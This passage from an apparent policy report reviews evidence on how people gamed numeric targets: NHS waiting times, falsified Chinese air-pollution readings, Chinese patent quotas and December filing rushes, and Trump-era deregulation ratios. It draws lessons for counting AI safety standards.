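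By this method, the target shortened the time that affected patients spent in A&E by 21 minutes. Doctors also gave more intensive treatment and admitted more patients to hospital, perhaps because admission ends the wait that the target measures. Deaths fell by 14%. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, puts this at about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012/13 alone. The extra treatment cost between £20,000 and £30,000 for each additional year of life in good health, roughly what the NHS routinely pays for new treatments.

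Bevan and Hood also list a spike in waits at four hours as a gaming response. In ambulance records, a similar spike was partly false because staff had altered the times. In A&E, it seems to have come largely from staff moving patients faster as the deadline approached. A spike alone is therefore not enough to determine whether staff cheated or hurried, and someone has to check it against a record that staff would find hard to alter, such as deaths.

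The extra admissions, rather than the shorter waits, might have saved lives. A column about the research on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their work, compares groups of patients whom the target affected to different degrees. Deaths fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, but did not fall more in those whose admissions rose more. The column says that this comparison is not causal. The overall estimate also depends on how well the method estimates what would have happened without the target, so the figure of 15,000 is less certain than it looks. Still, it is evidence about the outcome itself, which few studies of targets provide.

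### Blue-sky days in Chinese cities

China's central government also set targets for something people care about directly, but at first it let the officials it was judging do the measuring. City environmental bureaus measured three pollutants and combined the results into an air pollution index from 0 to 500. A day counted as a "blue-sky day" if the index was 100 or less. Chen, Jin and colleagues report in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data* that from 2003 a city needed at least 80% of the days in a year to be blue-sky days to qualify as a "national environmental protection model city", and that the threshold rose to 85% in 2007.

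The number of blue-sky days also affected a yearly ranking of 113 major cities, which mattered to officials competing for promotion. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, give the formula for 2006 to 2010. A city with automatic equipment received 20 points for air quality if at least 85% of its days were blue-sky days and none if fewer than 30% were. Between these limits it received

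20 × (p − 30%) / 55%,

where p is the share of blue-sky days. Each additional blue-sky day was therefore worth about a tenth of a point until the city reached 85%, and nothing after that. This was a count target with days as its items, and it had the usual weakness of a threshold. A reduction in the index from 400 to 150 earned nothing, although it would have done far more for people's lungs than a reduction from 101 to 99, which earned a whole day.

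Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential daily readings from the 113 cities for 2001 to 2010 and looked for a break at the cut-off. A city can reduce its pollution by closing factories for a week, but it can't control the wind well enough to land just below the limit again and again. Honest readings should therefore be about as common slightly above the cut-off as slightly below it. Their test measures

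θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋,

where f₊ is how common readings are just above the cut-off and f₋ is how common they are just below it. If the two are equal, θ is zero. If readings just below the limit are twice as common, θ is about −0.69.

The test found a statistically significant break of this kind in 61 cities, slightly more than half, for PM10, which is dust and other particles up to 10 micrometres across. Chance alone would produce such a break in about five or six cities. PM10 was the main pollutant on roughly three-quarters of the days that failed to qualify. The test found no such break for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom determined whether a day qualified. Suspicious readings were also more common on clear days with little wind, when poor visibility would not reveal the manipulation. Ghanem and Zhang call their evidence suggestive because they had no independent measurements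 for most cities. Their test would miss a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading, because this shifts the whole distribution without creating a break.

### Automatic monitors

In 2008 the US Embassy in Beijing began posting hourly readings of even finer particles on Twitter. The readings were usually worse than the official figures, and public distrust grew. At the time, city bureaus collected the official data and submitted them without outside validation, so they could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number. China revised its air quality standards in 2012 and built a national network of automatic monitoring stations, which sent readings to the central government in real time. The network compared neighbouring stations and raised an alert if their readings did not match.

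In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019) used the switch to measure how much cities had underreported pollution. They found the exact date of the switch in 123 cities with 654 stations. The PM10 instruments stayed the same, and there was no reason for air quality to change on the day the data route changed, so a sudden jump in the readings would point to earlier underreporting.

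Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after the switch, and stayed higher over the following year. Satellite measurements of haze did not jump. Cities might have picked a convenient date to switch, so Greenstone and colleagues also looked only at those that waited until the government's deadline, and found a larger increase, of 57 micrograms. The new system required more hours of readings for each daily average, but this did not explain the increase either. After the switch, readings no longer bunched at the thresholds in the air quality standards.

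Only some cities had cheated. Of the 74 cities with enough data for a separate estimate, 33 had a statistically significant increase, and in 12 it was more than 75 micrograms. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to have larger increases. The false figures probably also affected people's behaviour, because online searches for face masks tripled after the switch and searches for air filters rose by 17 to 20%. News about pollution increased at the same time, though, so some people may have been reacting to the publicity rather than the corrected numbers.

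### Cleaner air and later tampering

Satellite measurements suggest that the air did improve, with haze over the cities in the study trending downwards between 2011 and 2016. Reported PM10 rose in 2012 and 2013, while the satellites recorded a gradual improvement. Official reporting was becoming more honest at the time, but anyone relying on the official figures would have thought that policy was failing.

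It is less clear how much of the improvement was due to targets. China tightened its standards, published more information and began a national "war on pollution" within a few years, and there was no comparison region without these changes, as Scotland was for England. Greenstone and colleagues consider better data an important reason for the campaign's success. That is plausible, since a government that doesn't know where the air is worst can't do much about it. But their study measures how reporting changed, not how better reporting affected pollution, so the Chinese evidence on outcomes is weaker than the English evidence.

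Automatic monitors did not end gaming either. In 2015 the environment ministry announced a two-year investigation into faked air quality data, as Dialogue Earth reported. The following year police in the city of Xi'an arrested five environmental protection officials for sabotaging air quality detectors, partly by stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) adds that inspectors had found a new trade of consultants who helped firms falsify their emissions data. By then the country's top court and prosecutor's office had made tampering with monitoring equipment a crime.

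Doubts about local readings have continued. RT Magazine's *Local Monitoring Stations Under-report Air Pollution in China* describes an analysis of five large cities that found statistically significant differences between readings from local government stations and those from monitors at US embassies and consulates. Accurate readings can differ between parts of a city, so this is weaker evidence of misreporting than a jump in readings on a known date.

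Even so, tampering had become harder. Officials had once needed only to change a number in a report. Now they had to interfere with a machine without setting off an alert at the neighbouring stations, and they could go to prison for it.

### Why these targets did some good

The English and Chinese targets had the advantage of measuring something close to the outcome people wanted. A patient who gets a hip operation six months sooner has already benefited, and air with less dust in it is already safer to breathe. The targets did worst where the measure was further from the outcome, as at the eye department, where quick first appointments were supposed to represent good care for everyone.

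People with no stake in the result could also check what had happened. Patients knew how long they had waited, death records did not depend on a hospital's star rating, and satellite readings over Chinese cities did not depend on the mayor's prospects of promotion. Gaming flourished where such checks were missing, as when ambulance trusts timed their own responses and Chinese cities reported their own air quality. After 2012, Chinese officials still had good reason to want low readings, but they no longer controlled the data, and most of the underreporting that researchers could detect stopped.

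A count of documents has neither advantage by default. Publishing an AI standard completes only the first of the four steps. An outsider can easily confirm that 50 standards exist, but this doesn't show whether they had the intended effect, just as confirming that an ambulance left the depot doesn't show when it reached the patient.

Bevan and Hood recommend independent audits of the data, unannounced visits and some randomness in what inspectors examine, so that managers can't prepare only for the parts they know will count. For AI standards, a ministry could have outside experts read a random sample each year and ask firms whether they had changed anything because of them. This would discourage standards with little substance and provide evidence of uptake, perhaps even of compliance. The ministry would still have no equivalent of the death records, because nobody yet keeps a comparable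 register of the harms that AI standards are supposed to prevent.

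## China's patent targets

From about 2000, Chinese governments set targets for the number of patent applications. A patent application resembles an AI standard more than a hospital wait does, because it is a document that officials can count as soon as it arrives, though its value may not become clear for years. Patent offices keep detailed records, so researchers can study how the quality of applications changed as well as how many there were.

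A patent gives an inventor the sole right to exploit an invention for a limited time, in return for publishing how it works. China has three types. Invention patents protect new technical solutions and must meet the strictest requirements, utility models protect simpler improvements to a product's shape or structure, and design patents protect its appearance. *Haste Makes Waste?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that applications for Chinese invention patents rose from about 10,000 in 1990 (1% of the world total) to 1.5 million in 2020 (46%).

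### From national plans to city quotas

*Year-End Rush and Career Tournament* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) traces the policy to 1985, when China's first patent law took effect and the patent office began to help applicants with fees. In 2001 the office issued the first directive with an explicit growth target, 14% a year. Most provinces followed with their own targets in 2005 and 2006. About 60% of them aimed for growth of 10 to 15% a year, and another 15% chose 20%.

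In 2006 the central government also began a national campaign for home-grown innovation. Its science plan aimed for China to rank in the top five countries by 2020 for invention patents granted to its own nationals. The government later aimed for 2 million patent applications a year by 2015. Managing IP's *Why patenting targets won't help China innovate* reported that the patent office received more than 1.6 million applications in 2011, a third more than the year before.

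Local governments turned these aims into quotas. *Are Chinese Patent Applications Politically Driven?*, by Lei, Sun and Wright, collects examples from news reports. On 25 November 2011, the southern region of Guangxi announced that in January it would assess its cities' patent applications for 2011. The basic requirement was a 25% increase, and the cities had five weeks left to meet it. Anhui province asked its cities for increases of 20% to 40% in 2012. A state-owned power company in the city of Taiyuan had a quota from its parent company. These reports probably overstate how easily people met their quotas, since those who missed them had little reason to tell the press.

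Subsidies accompanied the quotas. According to *Essays on Using the IP System to Promote Innovation and Economic Growth* (Sun, 2016), Shanghai introduced China's first local patent subsidy in 1999, and by about 2003 almost every province had one. Most subsidies covered application fees, and some governments added a prize for granted patents.

Patent counts could also affect city leaders' careers. Since 1984 each level of government in China has appointed the leaders of the level directly below it, so a mayor's prospects depend on provincial leaders, who compare mayors across the province. *Impact of economic growth target constraints on enterprise technological innovation* describes a Communist Party notice from the end of 2013 that made scientific and technological innovation an essential part of such assessments. Patent counts were convenient for comparing mayors because cities often published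 their totals for the first nine months of the year, so everyone could see which cities were behind.

Chen and colleagues suggest that officials invited inventors for "a cup of tea", encouraged them to apply for patents on ideas they would not otherwise have patented, and helped with the cost. Patent agencies prepared the applications for a fee. One of the four economists received an advertisement from an agency offering a bulk discount for the year-end rush.

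Officials knew that the number of applications was a poor measure of innovation, but the alternatives were slow. An invention patent took an average of 966 days to be granted, and its usefulness could take even longer to become clear, so a mayor might have moved to another post before the results were known.

### Four ways to judge a patent

Researchers face the same problem as the officials but can wait. The simplest measure of quality is whether the patent office grants the application. A grant shows that an examiner considered the invention new and not obvious, but not that anyone wants to use it.

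Renewal is a closer measure of a patent's commercial value. Owners in many countries have to pay rising fees to keep a patent in force, and in the United States, keeping one for the full term cost $12,600 after 2013. An owner who pays presumably expects the patent to earn more than the fees.

Most studies measure a patent's value by counting the later patents that cite it. A patent cites the earlier inventions it builds on, so one that many later patents cite has probably been useful to other inventors. But patent examiners also add citations, and they added about 40% of those to the US patents that Sun studied. Sun found that examiners' citations were much less closely related to patent renewal than inventors' citations were, although earlier research had treated examiners' citations as the better sign of value. A count that combines the two is therefore a noisy measure.

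A newer method compares the texts. VoxChina's *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* explains how a language model can represent each patent as a list of 768 numbers, or a vector. The similarity of patents a and b is then

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

which is close to 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. A patent is novel if it differs from earlier patents and has had an impact if later patents resemble it. This avoids the problem of who added a citation, though an applicant who describes an old idea in unusual words might also look novel.

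### The December surge

*Government targets, end-of-year patenting rush and innovative performance in China* (Sun, Lei and colleagues, 2021) finds evidence of gaming in the timing of patent applications. Chinese applicants filed unusually many at the end of the year, and these were of lower quality than those filed in other months. The gap in quality widened after 2000, when patents became part of state planning, according to China IPR's *The End-of-Year Patenting Rush and Innovation in China*, a summary by one of the co-authors.

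Sun's thesis contains an earlier version of this research and shows how the comparison works. A surge in December could have innocent causes, such as staff clearing their desks before a holiday. Sun therefore compared the months before and after 2000, and used foreign firms that applied for patents in China as a further check. Foreign firms dealt with the same office and the same rules but had no mayor urging them to file. If D is the gap between December and July filings by Chinese firms, and F is the same gap for foreign firms, then

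effect = (D after 2000 − D before 2000) − (F after 2000 − F before 2000).

This is the method used to compare English and Scottish hospitals, with one more comparison added. Sun left out 1999 to 2001, when filings by Chinese firms rose and fell sharply for reasons that remain unclear.

December filings by Chinese firms rose by about 25% relative to what the comparison would predict, then January filings fell by about 26% and February filings by about 16%. Over the four months from November to February combined, Sun found an increase too small to distinguish from zero. Much of the surge therefore seems to have come from firms filing applications a few weeks early, much as the Soviet factories counted early October's tanks towards September's plan.

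Applications filed in November and December were about 7 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent (the average was 61%) and received about 15% fewer citations. Quality was still lower when Sun pooled the filings from both sides of the new year. A change of filing date alone would not have caused this, so the rush seems to have made some applications worse as well as earlier.

Part of the reason may be that firms divided single projects into several applications. In the first version of the research, Lei and colleagues found that applications filed in December were more likely to share inventors with one another, as they would if firms had done this. In that version they found no sign of lower quality in December, but they relied on grant rates and the number of inventors and did not compare the gap before and after 2000, so the later result is more convincing.

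Subsidies alone probably don't explain the surge. Private individuals could claim them too, and their filings also began to peak in December after 2000, but the peak was much smaller than for firms. This is consistent with officials pressuring firms. But governments introduced targets and subsidies within a few years of each other, and the comparison with foreign firms measures their combined effect.

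### More patents, but a smaller share of novel ones

The December studies compare some patents with others from the same year, so they can't show whether quality fell overall. *China's Low-Productivity Innovation Drive* (Ang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) examines the longer trend by measuring the novelty of 4.6 million patents filed in China between 1990 and 2014. It finds that the targets introduced from 2006, combined with political competition, led local governments to put relatively more effort into patents that were not novel. The total number of patents surged while the proportion of novel ones fell.

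A falling proportion of novel patents indicates lower efficiency, but not necessarily less innovation. Suppose a province goes from 100 patents, 30 of them novel, to 400 patents, 80 of them novel. The novel share has fallen from 30% to 20%, but the province has 50 more novel patents. Whether the campaign was worthwhile depends on what the 250 additional patents that weren't novel cost, and whether the 50 novel ones would have appeared without it.

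In *What Can Explain the Chinese Patent Explosion?*, Eberhardt and Helmers matched patent applications from the early 2000s with census records for 374,000 manufacturing firms. A few companies in information and communication technology filed a large share of the patents, and some of the increase in their filings came from doing more research. But Eberhardt and Helmers attribute the explosion of filings at the Chinese patent office to other factors, including subsidies that directly encouraged firms to apply.

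### How much did the subsidies matter?

Working out how many patents the subsidies produced requires an estimate of what firms would have done without them. The latest version of *Haste makes waste?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) estimates this with a model of an economy that grows as firms improve on one another's products. In the model, an innovation either starts a new line of improvement (radical) or adds to an existing one (incremental). Each incremental step in a line is about 14% smaller than the one before.

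In the model, governments pay a firm for the number of patents it holds, whatever their quality. Suppose a radical innovation is worth 10 to the firm and an incremental one is worth 4, so the radical one is worth 2.5 times as much. A subsidy of 2 for each raises the values to 12 and 6, which makes the radical one worth only twice as much. The subsidy gives the firm a reason to innovate more, but also to shift its effort towards small improvements. The worker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model makes a similar choice when only one task earns a bonus.

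In the data, Cao and colleagues call a patent radical if a US patent cited it and the two were applied for within five years of each other. They fitted the model to Chinese firms in the early 2010s, then removed the subsidies and recalculated. Slides they presented in May 2023 break down the results, and the totals for growth and welfare match those in the published version.

| Measure | Observed change compared with the trend before 2008 | Change due to subsidies in the model | Share of the observed change |
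|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patents | +34.6% | +10.1% | 29% |
| Share of radical patents | −40.9% | −22.9% | 56% |
| Quality of incremental patents relative to radical ones | −20.3% | −15.3% | 75% |

The subsidies therefore explain less than a third of the surge but more than half of the fall in the radical share. They also slow the yearly growth of productivity by 0.19 percentage points. More innovation by itself would have raised growth by 0.17 points, but this gain is smaller than the loss from crowding more and more small improvements into the same product lines, which comes to 0.26 points. The shift away from radical innovation costs another 0.07 points. (These parts do not add up exactly to the total.)

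These percentages come from comparing two economies within a model, unlike a drop in citations, which is measured. They also changed as the work developed: an earlier abstract on ABFER's *Annual Conference* page put the welfare loss at 9%, while the published estimate is 3.31%. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out the possibility that firms learn from small innovations how to make large ones. If such learning is important, the subsidies did less harm than estimated. The number of radical patents is also uncertain, because US inventors may overlook a good Chinese patent.

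The direction of the result seems more reliable than its size, because the direction follows from paying the same amount for patents of unequal value. Cao and colleagues find that subsidies for education and skilled labour would do better, since radical innovation needs more skilled people. In their model, a small increase in the education subsidy raises productivity growth from 1.97% to 2.07% a year, while a similar increase in the patent subsidy lowers it to 1.96%.

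### Targets or promotion contests

Sun and colleagues blamed the targets for the year-end rush. Chen and colleagues think the underlying cause was the contest between officials and that the targets only made the rush worse. Their argument starts with two contestants who can see each other's results halfway through. A mayor who gets ahead by September alerts the rival, who then tries harder. The rival has no time to respond to what the mayor does in December, so effort is more useful at the end. Their model predicts a rush even without targets, with the biggest rush among those who are behind.

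To test this, Chen and colleagues used 26.4 million applications from 358 cities between 1985 and 2019. For each city and year, they calculated the share of applications filed in November and December. It averaged 21.8%, compared with the 16.7% expected if filings were spread evenly over the year. They then sorted the cities in each province into five groups by how much their January to September filings had grown since the previous year. The year-end share was 4.7 percentage points higher in the slowest-growing group than in the fastest-growing one.

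That pattern fits both explanations, because a city with slow growth is also likely to miss its target. But rivals can still overtake a city after it has met its target and no longer needs to rush to reach it. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at cities whose filings had already grown by at least 20% by September, more than most provinces required. These cities also rushed at the end of the year. Among them, further growth made no clear difference to the rush, but rank did, with a gap of 2.7 points between the bottom and top groups. Rank also mattered before 2001, when there was no national growth target. The gap between the top and bottom cities widened after 2005, which suggests that provincial targets intensified the competition.

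One problem with the ranking test is that filings from January to September determine a city's rank and also count toward the yearly total used to calculate its year-end share. A city that normally files 100 applications by September, 10 in October and 20 in the last two months has a year-end share of 15.4%. If by chance it files only 80 by September and the usual number after that, its rank drops and its year-end share rises to 18.2%, although nobody has hurried to file. This difference of 2.8 points is about as large as the one among cities that had passed 20% growth. Chen and colleagues consider a significant correlation of this kind unlikely, but the example shows how it could arise.

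The year-end rush existed before 2001, and it also occurred in cities that were well ahead of their targets. Neither finding depends on the ranking. Both are good evidence that targets were not the only cause, but weaker evidence for the contest, because holidays and annual budgets can also produce a rush. South Korea has no national growth target but still has a year-end surge in patent applications, and foreign firms also filed somewhat more in China in December.

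Patent agencies handled their largest share of applications in December, especially in cities with a strong year-end rush. For most of the year, the applications they handled were about as good as those that inventors filed themselves, but in November and December they were clearly worse. This suggests that someone was arranging for weak applications at the end of the year, whether to meet a target or to overtake a neighbour.

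Chen and colleagues also disagree with Sun about where the extra applications came from. They find that a city's rank had no effect on its filings early the next year, and conclude that lagging cities added poor applications instead of bringing forward good ones. Both accounts could be partly right. If firms in every city moved some filings from January to December, the shift would show up in Sun's national comparison but not in a comparison between high-ranked and low-ranked cities.

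If the contest is the main cause, a count target without one should do less damage. People who were behind would still hurry, but those who had reached the number could stop, because they wouldn't need to keep up with a neighbour. Abolishing the target but still ranking people by the same count would achieve much less than ending the contest. This is an inference, since all the cities in the data took part in the contest and the data therefore can't isolate the effect of a target. It suggests that a national target for AI standards would be less likely to cause a rush if one committee were responsible for it than if provinces competed to contribute. Competition is a realistic concern, because local governments also subsidise the drafting of standards, which also peaks in December.

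### Ending the subsidies and policing the filings

China's patent office recognised the problem fairly early. Its strategy for 2011 to 2020 emphasised invention patents owned per million people instead of growth in applications, and in 2013 it issued guidance on improving quality. Chen and colleagues report that the number of applications was still a key measure of local officials' performance.

The government made a stronger correction on 27 January 2021, when it decided to stop subsidising patent applications. China IPR treats this as an implicit admission that planned targets had caused problems, and suggests that research on the year-end rush may have helped persuade officials.

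The office also investigates what it calls irregular applications. According to China IP Law Update's *CNIPA Releases Report on the Development of Building a Strong Intellectual Property*, applicants may not submit several applications with essentially the same content, invent experimental data, or use a computer program to generate inventions at random. They also may not claim inventions that are plainly beyond their research capacity, or spread related applications across different names, places and dates to avoid detection. Agencies that help applicants do any of this also break the rules.

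In 2024 China's patent office investigated 597,000 irregular applications, down 27% from 815,000 in 2021. China IP Law Update calculates that this was about 10.2% of all applications that year, assuming the figure includes all three types of patent. The fall may mean that people filed fewer irregular applications, that the office searched less thoroughly, or that applicants got better at avoiding detection. Even if filings did fall, applicants were still submitting hundreds of thousands of suspect applications three years after the decision to end the subsidies.

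Officials still count patents, but they now report "high-value" invention patents, which reached 14 per 10,000 people in 2024, up 2.2 from the year before. This is better than counting every application if the criteria for high value are hard to meet without a good invention.

### Has quality improved?

Most of the evidence on patent quality predates the correction. Ang and colleagues' data end in 2014, Cao and colleagues fitted their model to data from the early 2010s, and Chen and colleagues' citation records end in 2016. Researchers counting citations over five years have had to wait until 2026 even for patents filed in 2021.

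ITIF's *China Isn't Just Spending More on Innovation, It's Getting Better at Innovation* (2026) reports that China's high-tech industries filed 972 patent applications per 10,000 research staff in 2005 and 3,210 in 2024. Applications per 100 million yuan of research spending rose from 46 to 62. ITIF interprets these increases as growing efficiency, but a firm that splits each invention into three applications would also triple its applications per researcher. The figures don't show whether the increases come from better research or from the practices that the patent office has been trying to stop.

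Wu and Lin (2023), in *Why China is becoming a real innovator*, reject the charge that China has put quantity before quality, and point out that it ranked 11th of 132 economies in the Global Innovation Index. They add that this rank was partly due to its number of invention patents. The index is therefore not an independent check on whether that number reflects real innovation.

Share prices are a better check, because investors lose money if they overvalue a patent. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) estimates a patent's value from unusual movements in the owner's share price around the grant date. Chinese listed firms' AI patents were worth more than their other patents in every subfield, though less on average than American ones. If firms had obtained these patents mainly to claim subsidies, investors would have had less reason to react. But listed companies are probably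 not the most prone to obtaining patents for subsidies, and comparing AI patents with other patents doesn't show whether Chinese patents in general have improved since 2021.

### Waste that produces a few winners

One can accept nearly all of this evidence and still defend the campaign. *China's Innovation Drive* (Ang, 2026) describes the Chinese approach as "spray and pray": it produces enormous output, most attempts fail, and people judge it less by its efficiency than by whether a few real champions emerge. In Ang's account, the government mobilises everyone towards a national priority, tolerates a good deal of gaming and waste, and then corrects course. Patent policy fits this pattern well, with mobilisation from 2001, especially after 2006, and a serious correction in 2021.

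The argument is strongest where a few successes are worth more than all the failures cost. A company can build a business on one excellent patent and ignore a thousand useless ones. Eberhardt and Helmers found that patents were concentrated among a few technology companies, which is consistent with this. But those companies were also spending more on research, and may have succeeded without patent targets. Boeing (2020), in *Innovative China*, concludes more generally that government intervention in Chinese innovation, through subsidies or state ownership, has often done worse than market-based alternatives.

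A few outstanding successes matter less with safety standards than with patents. An excellent standard for testing medical models doesn't make up for a weak one for chatbots, and a firm that follows the weak one may believe it has done enough.

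## Counting regulations in the United States

While China's patent targets pushed officials to produce more documents, President Donald Trump has twice set a target for removing regulations in the United States, by ordering agencies to find old ones to repeal whenever they issued a new one. A federal regulation is a binding rule that an agency issues to carry out an act of Congress. To repeal one, the agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, and explain its final decision, just as it does when issuing a new one.

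### Two for one, then ten for one

Executive Order 13771, *Reducing Regulation and Controlling Regulatory Costs* (Federal Register, 2017), required an agency that proposed or issued a new regulation to identify at least two existing ones for repeal. President Donald Trump signed it in January 2017, and President Joe Biden revoked it in January 2021. Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), in January 2025, raising the minimum to ten. The new order also widened the meaning of "regulation" to include guidance documents, memoranda and policy statements, on the grounds that businesses have to understand these too.

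Both orders combined the ratio with a limit on costs. For each agency,

total incremental cost = costs of new regulatory actions − savings from deregulatory actions.

In fiscal year 2017 this total could not exceed zero. In fiscal year 2025, which ended in September, it had to be "significantly less than zero". For later years the White House budget office, OMB, gives each agency an allowance, which may permit an increase in costs or require a reduction. An agency that wants to issue a rule costing $50 million must find ten rules to repeal. If its allowance is zero, those repeals must save at least $50 million in total. The agency can exceed its allowance if a law requires the rule or the head of OMB agrees.

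### What counts as one

The definitions come from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews regulations. *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025) counts a new rule as a regulatory action only if it is final, imposes costs and is "significant". Significant rules include those with a yearly economic effect of $100 million or more, and smaller ones that, for example, raise new legal or policy issues. A deregulatory action is any final action that lowers costs, however slightly. It can be a repeal, a new guidance document or a shorter form.

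Suppose an agency makes 20 small changes in a year, none of which counts as significant. Ten each add $2 million to firms' costs and ten each save $2 million. The total burden on firms stays the same, but the agency has taken ten deregulatory actions and no regulatory ones.

Agencies may also count significant proposals from before Trump's return to office if they formally withdraw them, but they can't claim savings for these. They don't have to offset rules that only move money between taxpayers and the beneficiaries of public programmes, as many Medicare rules do. The 2017 guidance defined the two kinds of action in much the same way. The White House's *Memorandum Implementing Executive Order 13771* (2017) left out independent agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the 2025 order includes them.

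### The official ratios

The Trump administration reported 22 deregulatory actions for every regulatory one in fiscal year 2017, and savings of $8.1 billion, according to *Accounting for Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 13771* (Dooling, Febrizio and Perez, 2019). By July 2020 Trump was claiming a ratio of nearly eight to one. The official tally for significant actions alone was 240 to 97 for 2017 to 2020, or about 2.5 to one, according to *A provisional look at the Trump 2.0 deregulation record* by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation.

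The ratio for fiscal year 2025 was far higher. OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* reports 646 deregulatory actions and 5 regulatory ones, a ratio of 129 to one. Only 218 of the 646 changed the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of binding rules. The ratio is 43 to one if only those are counted.

Because only five actions counted as regulatory, small changes in classification have a large effect on the headline ratio. Five more would have halved it. The administration issued 43 economically significant rules (those above the $100 million threshold) in its first year, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026). That is far more than five, although some of the 43 presumably cut costs or fell under an exemption, and the two counts cover slightly different periods.

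The White House (2025) put the savings at $211.8 billion, or more than $600 per American. This is a present value, the discounted sum of savings expected in all future years. OIRA converts the $600 to just over $40 a year.

The 2026 figures are mostly dollar amounts. Revell's *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (2026) reports that in July the administration published a plan to target 702 rules and save $1.5 trillion. By October the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) alone claimed more than $1.6 trillion in estimated savings, according to WMAL's *EPA Says It Saved $1.6 Trillion in Deregulation* (2026). The agency had attributed over $1.3 trillion to a single repeal, which counts as one in the ratio and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Actions to Slash Red Tape Fall Short of Early Promises*, still had to hold up in court.

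### The recount

In *Deregulatory Deceptions*, Coglianese, Sarin and Shapiro (2020) checked the first-term claims against the agenda of rules that agencies publish twice a year. They counted 1,969 actions listed as completed in the editions from autumn 2017 to spring 2020, excluding withdrawn proposals and the work of independent agencies. The administration had labelled 492 of these actions deregulatory and 87 regulatory. It had classed 1,116 as exempt or not subject to the order and 274 as "other", so the ratio left out about 71% of the actions.

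The result depends on which of these actions one compares:

| Actions compared | Deregulatory | Other side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions labelled deregulatory or regulatory | 492 | 87 | 5.7 to 1 |
| Significant actions with those labels | 162 | 76 | 2.1 to 1 |
| Economically significant actions with those labels | 42 | 38 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Significant actions, with every unlabelled or exempt one on the other side | 162 | 333 | 1 to 2.1 |

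The last row is the least reliable because it counts every exempt or "other" action as a new burden, though some only transferred money or changed little. Coglianese and colleagues doubt that transfers account for most of the exclusions. Even so, the third row is stronger evidence against the administration because it uses the administration's own labels. The second row is close to the official ratio of 2.5 to one for significant actions, so the two sides disagree more about whether small repeals should count than about what agencies did.

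The recount also showed that the official yearly lists included withdrawn proposals, repeals of guidance and delays to rules that were not repealed. For example, the list in OIRA (2017) includes a delay in applying a rule about financial advisers' duties. Coglianese had earlier compared the official ratio to removing 22 copies of *Peter Rabbit* from a shelf for every copy of *War and Peace* added.

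### Bacon and company ownership

In the list of completed actions in OIRA's *Regulatory Reform Report*, large and small deregulatory actions each count as one. One entry from the Agriculture Department repeals sampling rules for "pumped" bacon, which producers inject with a curing solution. A Treasury entry revises a requirement for companies to report who owns them. This revision is probably the source of the $129 billion in savings that the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deregulation’s year-end illusion* attributes to the Treasury's financial crimes bureau.

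A costly new rule also counts as one. Suppose the Agriculture Department issued a rule that cost firms $100 million every year. OIRA converts a permanent yearly cost to a present value by dividing it by 0.07, so the rule would cost

$100 million / 0.07 ≈ $1.43 billion.

The department's 73 deregulatory actions in 2025 saved $136 million in total, or about $1.9 million each. Ten average ones would save $19 million. The department could therefore meet the ten-for-one target while adding about $1.4 billion to firms' costs. Only the cost cap would stop it. (In fact the department reported no new regulatory actions that year.)

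The count also depends heavily on what agencies treat as a single action. Tax Notice 2025-22 appears eight times in the list because it declared eight old documents obsolete. Counting it eight times is defensible if the aim is to count what agencies repealed, but a new rule with eight requirements would count only once. The Transportation Department has 16 separate entries for updates to pipeline safety standards, and most of these entries name a single technical standard. Two other entries are titled "periodic standards update", which suggests that one rule could have covered several standards. It is unclear from the entries whether the department split the updates to raise its total. The same question arises when Chinese associations split standards.

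### Did the ratio make agencies review old rules?

Defenders of the ratio say that small repeals belong in the count because agencies have little reason to revisit a rule after issuing it, and many minor burdens can add up to a large one. OIRA argues that counting repeals of any size encourages agencies to consider unnecessary burdens "whether large or small", and compares its approach to earlier reforms in Canada and Britain. Dooling and colleagues accept that there were some good reasons for the definitions and that OIRA was fairly open about them, but conclude that the definitions made the ratio less meaningful. In the first term, OMB's *M-17-23* also required agencies to report how many evaluations they had carried out to find possible repeals. In *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results*, written for the campaign group Americans for Prosperity, Owens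 (2026) credits the 2025 results to disciplined review.

Agencies did look through old documents, but the GW Regulatory Studies Center found that most of the changes to the Code concerned programmes that were already obsolete. The Agriculture Department removed tobacco rules for programmes that Congress had ended more than 20 years earlier, and the tax service withdrew guidance on provisions that Congress had repealed. These removals leave people looking up the law with less to read, but they save firms little if the firms had already stopped following the rules. The other 428 actions were guidance, policy letters and internal documents. New administrations routinely reverse many such documents from their predecessors, even without a target.

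Some of the counted actions would also have happened anyway. The administration reported 176 deregulatory actions for fiscal year 2018, but Reason's *Trump Brags About Deregulation* notes that many had begun under President Barack Obama. The total volume of rules did not fall either. Coglianese and colleagues found that the Code grew from 185,053 pages in 2016 to 185,984 in 2019, although Trump said in July 2020 that the administration had removed nearly 25,000 pages of regulations.

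### Did the cost cap correct for size?

The Competitive Enterprise Institute considers the freeze on net new costs, rather than the ratio, the centrepiece of the first-term programme. In principle a cap solves the bacon problem, because a repeal that saves $2 million can offset only $2 million of new costs. The two measures differ widely in the 2025 accounts. Three of the 646 actions produced more than 80% of the claimed savings, while 14 agencies with a combined 108 deregulatory actions reported savings that came to zero in the official table, which is in millions of dollars.

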